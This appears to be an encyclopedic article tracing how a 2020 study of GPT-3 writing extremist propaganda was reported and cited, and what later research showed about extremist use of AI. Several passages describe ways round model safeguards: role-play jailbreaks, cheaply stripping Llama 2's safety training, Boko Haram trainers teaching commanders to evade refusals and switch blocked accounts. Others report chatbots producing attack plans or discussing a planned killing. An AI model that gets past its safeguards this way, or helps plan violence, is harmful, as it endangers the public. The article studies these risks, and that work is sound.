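Reporters concentrated on the QAnon bot. The day after the release, Gizmodo Australia described GPT-3 as having been "trained" on conspiracy material, neo-Nazi forums and manifestos. That wording obscures the study's main finding, that GPT-3 needed no further training. According to Anna Phillips's weekly news summary for CTEC, the technology news site The Register interviewed both researchers about how easily they had primed the model.

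Two months before a US presidential election, Kyle Wiggers's VentureBeat article *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don't stop them* presented the study as a warning about political misinformation. Wiggers reported that OpenAI was experimenting with filters for toxic language, which would ideally block antisemitic text but allow neutral discussion of Judaism. He also overstated a result by writing that GPT-3's manifestos instructed readers on subjects such as making weapons. McGuffie and Newhouse had written that about extremist manifestos in general.

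Renée DiResta, who studied online manipulation at Stanford, brought the CTEC study to a wider audience in her Atlantic article *In the Future, Propaganda Will Be Computer-Generated*, parts of which GPT-3 wrote. Phillips reported that DiResta used the study as an example of how people might abuse the model.

In February 2023, Brooke Borel quoted the QAnon answers in Undark's *How Does ChatGPT — and Its Maker — Handle Vaccine Conspiracies?* and then asked ChatGPT about microchips in vaccines and other conspiracy theories, which it rejected. But Borel didn't mention the three slanted examples or the neutral answers that GPT-3 had given without them, so her comparison makes GPT-3 look more conspiratorial than it was. A better comparison is between ChatGPT's two responses to a request to write in the voice of a well-known opponent of vaccines. It had recently complied when The New York Times made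 the request, but it refused when Borel repeated it.

### Citations and influence

Researchers soon brought the paper into the wider debate about harms from language models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used it twice in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that language models combine words according to statistical patterns, without any intention to communicate, and that readers supply the meaning. To illustrate this, they reprinted the beginning of the Wagner dialogue, which they called coherent and on-topic. They didn't mention that the passage gives Utkin a false career. Doing so would have helped their argument, because a reader could easily mistake the fluent biography for a researched one.

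Bender and colleagues also raised the possibility of a group filling recruitment boards with text in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. This would be an easy way to make a newcomer feel surrounded by like-minded people, and the group wouldn't care whether the posts were true. By citing CTEC, Bender and colleagues brought its concern to people who study language technology, but they added no new evidence about recruitment.

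*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a DeepMind survey by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), made a narrower claim. It cited the CTEC paper for the finding that simple prompts could make GPT-3 imitate violent far-right communities. The survey placed this finding under cheaper and more effective disinformation, an "anticipated" risk whose likelihood needed further analysis. Weidinger and colleagues also considered it unclear whether malicious users had enough incentive to choose language models over simpler methods. This is a fair reading of the CTEC study, which tested what GPT-3 could write but not whether any group wanted to use the model.

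The clearest case of the paper shaping later research is the work of Stephane Baele. In a 2022 guide for Britain's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), he credited McGuffie and Newhouse with a "much-needed first exploration" and considered theirs the only existing work to take extremist propaganda seriously as a use of language models. He thought no one had tested whether fine-tuned models could write credible extremist text, and he and two colleagues set out to do so by surveying experts.

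Baele's description of the paper is partly wrong. He wrote that the researchers had prompted GPT-2, which confuses the 2020 study with the one from 2019. He also wrote that OpenAI had commissioned the assessment, but McGuffie and Newhouse credit only the academic access program and don't mention payment or a request from the company. OpenAI's help with access is still relevant to the study's independence.

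The two studies also differ on how easy the task was. McGuffie and Newhouse wrote that short prompts and very little experimentation produced text that would be believable in far-right communities. Baele concluded that nobody could mass-produce truly convincing extremist prose with an unmodified model, because each movement has its own jargon and habits and members would quickly notice mistakes. Even after fine-tuning, his team's model generated a lot of obvious junk. Most of the usable text needed small corrections from someone who knew the jargon, and longer passages needed more.

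Baele's account is more convincing on this point because his team generated thousands of outputs and reported the failures, but it doesn't make the threat negligible. According to the CREST guide, the main danger is that a few people could produce much more propaganda by editing a machine's drafts. Baele expected groups that take pride in their theology to hesitate to do this unless they ran short of people or money. Even then, they might keep human writing for an official website and use synthetic text on an unofficial Telegram channel. He also suggested that opponents could use the same method to disrupt extremist forums or write material meant to draw people away from them.

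An effect on OpenAI's own work is harder to find. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, cites the 2019 report that CTEC's researchers co-authored, but only for the general point that language models could affect society in many ways. Its sections on harmful content and disinformation don't cite the GPT-3 paper. The listed fields of its outside experts include disinformation, chemistry and nuclear risk but not terrorism, and its acknowledgments don't list McGuffie or Newhouse among the testers. OpenAI did train GPT-4 to refuse many harmful requests, and one of its rubrics for grading answers has a category for content about extremist ideologies and organizations. The CTEC study may have contributed to these measures, but the system card doesn't mention a connection.

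## What later research and events showed

In 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's preventive measures strong and worried about a copy of GPT-3 that lacked them. CTEC's later writing expressed less confidence in the measures. In an undated research note for the center that refers to events of November 2023, Sam Jackson and J.M. Berger argued that AI companies were a few years behind in moderating what people made with chatbots and image generators.

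### CTEC's later writing

Jackson and Berger traced part of the problem to training data. Companies train their models on huge amounts of web text, and journalists had found neo-Nazi, sovereign citizen and conspiracy sites in it. Extremists write a lot, so their sites supply more text than comparable mainstream ones. A filter can delete ethnic slurs from a model's output, but a racist novel would still convey racism without them.

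The note relies on examples instead of tests. The watchdog Media Matters had reported that people were using DALL-E 3, an image generator built into Microsoft's Bing, to make pictures with Nazi symbols. Users had also found they could get around a chatbot's rules by telling it to play a model that had none, a trick known as a jailbreak. Other products had few rules to begin with, and one of them, FreedomGPT, produced racist text.

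Such findings are hard to repeat, partly because a company can change a hosted model between two tests without telling anyone. In another example, a user reported that ChatGPT gave only Latino names when asked to name a fictional drug dealer and sex trafficker. When Jackson and Berger tried, one answer suggested that OpenAI had just added a safeguard, and another contained mostly, but not only, Latino names.

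Jackson and Berger also thought generative AI would keep getting more attention than it deserved. They had seen AI-made misinformation about the war in Gaza, though not on a large scale, and expected much more of it as extremists and governments gained skill. They warned against using chatbots to counsel radicalized people without close expert supervision, because chatbots generate false information.

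### Whether readers believe synthetic text

McGuffie and Newhouse had themselves judged that GPT-3's output would pass as authentic in far-right communities. Baele, Naserian and Katz asked other specialists a similar question in *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, published online in 2024. They generated paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines and posts in the style of a forum for incels (men who define themselves by their lack of sexual partners and often blame women for it). The texts received high credibility scores and confused leading experts.

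The survey provides better evidence than the 2020 paper did, because the judges hadn't produced the texts, but it may not show what a model can do alone. In the earlier work that Baele described for CREST, most of the usable text had needed a specialist's corrections. If the survey texts were edited the same way, the scores measure the combined work of a person and a model.

The survey also leaves out the people propaganda is meant to reach. A scholar of incel forums knows the vocabulary but isn't a lonely teenager looking for company or a member who has posted there every day for years.

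Studies of ordinary readers have used news articles. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of texts written by humans or by one of six language models. Their average ratings of whether a human or a machine had written a text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between human and machine texts. If the ratings followed a bell curve, one kind of text would outscore the other in only about 51% of random pairs. Open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's size, did as well as OpenAI's much more advanced GPT-4o.

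Practice with chatbots seems to make people much better at spotting machine-written text. In the experiments in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), each judge assessed 60 articles, half of them machine-written. Non-experts did about as well as guessing, while five people who often used ChatGPT for writing were highly accurate without special training. Members of an extremist forum who use chatbots at work might therefore recognize a newcomer whose posts are machine-written. But a two-line post contains much less evidence than an article, and a model fine-tuned on their own forum wouldn't write like ChatGPT.

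### Unregulated copies

A smaller version of the copy that McGuffie and Newhouse feared appeared within two years. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI developer who makes YouTube videos, trained a language model on three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, an anonymous forum popular with the far right. He then used a bot to add tens of thousands of the model's posts to the board. Kilcher started with GPT-J, an open-weight model that anyone could download and retrain outside its maker's control. Baele's handbook chapter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, mistakenly identifies the original model as GPT-3.

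Kilcher's experiment is also the closest thing to the whole-forum test that the 2020 paper recommended. Baele says human users took a long time to understand why their board had become so busy, and he takes this as evidence that the posts were highly credible. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because posters on the board are anonymous and had little reason to check who was answering them. Baele also notes that users got many more replies reinforcing their views, but he cites no measurement of whether those views changed.

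Others soon adapted more capable models. In 2023, 4chan users customized Meta's Llama into an antisemitic chatbot, and researchers at the AI company Palisade showed that they could cheaply remove the safety training from its successor, Llama 2. Kilcher and the Palisade researchers used fine-tuning, which GPT-3 had seemed to make unnecessary. But one person could fine-tune a model once and then share it with people who had no technical skill.

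On May 26, 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted 368,944 text-generation models, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Many were variants of the same few originals, so the count overstates how many distinct models there were. More importantly, a downloaded model stays available whatever its maker later decides.

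Tech Against Terrorism measured the effect of removing safeguards by sending 27 leading models requests based on real terrorist cases. Each request was a simple, single question without a jailbreak. The German broadcaster DW reported that 32% of the more than 2,300 requests produced usable information. Open models stripped of their safety controls complied almost every time. Later accounts give different figures. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models failed, which counts models rather than answers. The benchmark tested help for attackers, so it doesn't show how well the stripped models write propaganda.

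A 32% rate across leading models also suggests that the makers' own safeguards were weaker than McGuffie and Newhouse had assumed. According to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported on November 18, 2026, that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. Copies did prove easy to misuse, but many of the extremists and attackers in the cases below used ordinary commercial chatbots.

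### Propaganda in practice

Extremists' most visible use of AI has been to make pictures and video, which GPT-3 couldn't do. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Macdonald and Czerwinsky, October 2026) summarized part of a report published through the Christchurch Call, an initiative against terrorist content online. Macdonald and Czerwinsky had compared jihadists, the extreme right, incels and other violent misogynists, and networks devoted to violence for its own sake.

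All four used AI to make and edit images, but for different purposes. Jihadists mostly avoided gore, which can trigger moderation software, and human faces, which their reading of Islam forbids. They preferred lions, horsemen and places of prayer. Some hid their message in pictures of luxurious rooms with a propaganda video playing on the television. Right-wing extremists made jokes out of mass murderers. They put the Christchurch attacker on a child's pink bicycle and showed others as dancers and DJs, often with the number of their victims written across the image. Some of these images drew thousands of reactions on platforms such as TikTok.

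A week later, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argued that generic safeguards miss much of this material because they check for famous names, slogans, weapons and open incitement. A picture of a man on a pink bicycle, for example, contains none of these. CTEC's staff had the kind of knowledge needed to recognize it, which supports the center's original reason for working with OpenAI. The summary gives examples but no counts, so it can't show how much extremist imagery comes from AI.

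Synthetic text has been less prominent. Baele's chapter includes two cases of the extremist text generation that McGuffie and Newhouse had foreseen, the Llama chatbot on 4chan and users' conversations there with a racist version of ChatGPT. In neither case did a movement fill a forum with invented members to attract recruits. Baele calls extremist uses of AI "sporadic and disjointed" and not yet part of any coherent strategy. Secret use would be hard to count, however, because a well-run synthetic forum would look real.

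Extremists later took up machine translation, as CTEC's Russian test had suggested they might. Islamic State supporters used AI to transcribe and translate Arabic statements for wider audiences. This use is modest, but it means a movement doesn't have to find trustworthy people who speak the language.

Making extremist content easier to produce doesn't guarantee an audience for it. VOX-Pol's *Assessing the Role of GAI Music in the Context of Extremism* found that right-wing extremists shared songs made with AI music generators on a few platforms, mostly 4chan and Telegram and less often the white nationalist forum Stormfront. Only a small fraction of users made or listened to the songs.

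### Private conversations and attack planning

McGuffie and Newhouse expected extremists to aim synthetic text at other people. Several later cases instead involved one person talking privately with a chatbot. In the earliest, little more than a year after their paper, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, where he was carrying a crossbow. He regarded Sarai, a chatbot on the companion app Replika, as his girlfriend and had discussed with it his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. No extremist had built Sarai or tried to recruit Chail through it.

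CSIS expects this kind of relationship to be perhaps the most socially significant effect of AI on terrorism. Friends, relatives and recruiters have traditionally drawn people into violent movements, and a chatbot can do some of what they did by answering questions, agreeing with grievances and always being available. GPT-3's forum threads could only give a newcomer the appearance of company, whereas a companion chatbot responds to the user one on one. CSIS also cautions that most isolated people never become terrorists, and nobody can tell whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without Sarai.

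Attackers have also used chatbots to prepare. The man behind the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to evade the police, according to the security association ASIS. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months working on a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three girls at his school in May 2025. The 2020 paper had tested manifestos as propaganda for others to read, whereas the boy used the chatbot as an editor and adviser on his own manifesto. The family of a child wounded in the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker. Unlike that allegation, the Las Vegas account is based on investigation logs.

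Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova tried to collect such cases in *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague. They counted at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. They analysed twelve violent plots in which chatbots had played a part, and excluded propaganda.

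The count shows that the practice is real and no longer limited to one or two notorious cases. It can't show whether chatbots make plots more likely or more deadly, since that would require comparing them with plots that didn't involve a chatbot. It probably also misses some cases, because researchers learn of chatbot use only if investigators search a suspect's devices and publish what they find. As more people use chatbots for everything, more attackers will have used them, even if the advice makes no difference.

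### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence about an organized group comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two rival factions. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in the country's northeast in summer 2025 and early 2026.

The members said both factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves. They passed questions up to commanders or to the unit, whose members consulted a chatbot and sent the answer back down. The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions for several services, and members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

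Foreign jihadists provided the training. Former members of the faction aligned with the Islamic State described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers brought laptops and taught commanders how to write requests and get around refusals. If a company blocked an account, users moved to another. OpenAI could control access to GPT-3 in 2020 because it approved its few users individually, but blocking an account is much less effective when a determined group can open a new one.

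Members said they used AI to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, improve explosives, adjust tactics and review past attacks. They believed AI had given them more powerful bombs and better-coordinated operations. McGuffie and Newhouse had tested none of these uses, and their QAnon and Iron March samples gave little reason to expect them.

The former fighters Juelich interviewed may have misremembered or exaggerated, and 27 accounts can't show how widespread the practice is. Members of rival factions gave similar accounts but said they had been trained through different contacts, which makes the general picture more believable. Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and doesn't claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Juelich also didn't test whether the group's methods would defeat the latest safeguards.

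### How much difference AI makes

Two months before HSToday reported on the Nigerian study, three specialists at Coventry University argued in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that many warnings about terrorists and AI were exaggerated (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026). They accepted that AI makes propaganda and research on targets faster and cheaper. But they saw little evidence that it greatly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks, and they doubted that more propaganda would win many more recruits.

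Their argument about propaganda applies directly to the 2020 paper. People filter what they read through their existing beliefs and relationships, and often ignore it. Everyone else can produce more text too, so extremist posts must compete with more and more machine-made material for the same limited attention. Like Baele, they thought that religious movements especially could lose standing with their supporters by relying on a machine.

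Later events weakened another part of Glazzard and colleagues' argument. They cited an unpublished observation by the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer that jihadists didn't appear to be using generative AI, because they had no operational need for it. They also pointed out that only 13% of people in Chad were online in 2025. But Boko Haram, which operates around Lake Chad, gave laptops to a few trained people and had everyone else send in questions, so the national average is a poor measure of the group's access to AI.

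Their doubts about results have held up better. CSIS reached a similar conclusion in July and expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and groups have little reason to abandon methods that work. Many attacks fail because the attacker is frightened, inexperienced or badly organized, which a chatbot can't fix. CSIS therefore expects lower-level attackers to become modestly more competent, but adds that small improvements matter when a capable group already attacks often, as Boko Haram does. The two assessments aren't fully independent, since CSIS quotes the Coventry article's complaint about speculative worst cases.

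Official assessments in Europe don't show a sudden change either. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 41 reports by security and intelligence services in 23 European Union countries and found a threat that was persistent "rather than fundamentally transformed". Most of those reports date from 2025, so they cover little of the period in which the ICCT found plots. National threat levels are also a crude measure, and they could easily stay the same even if individual attackers became slightly more skilled.
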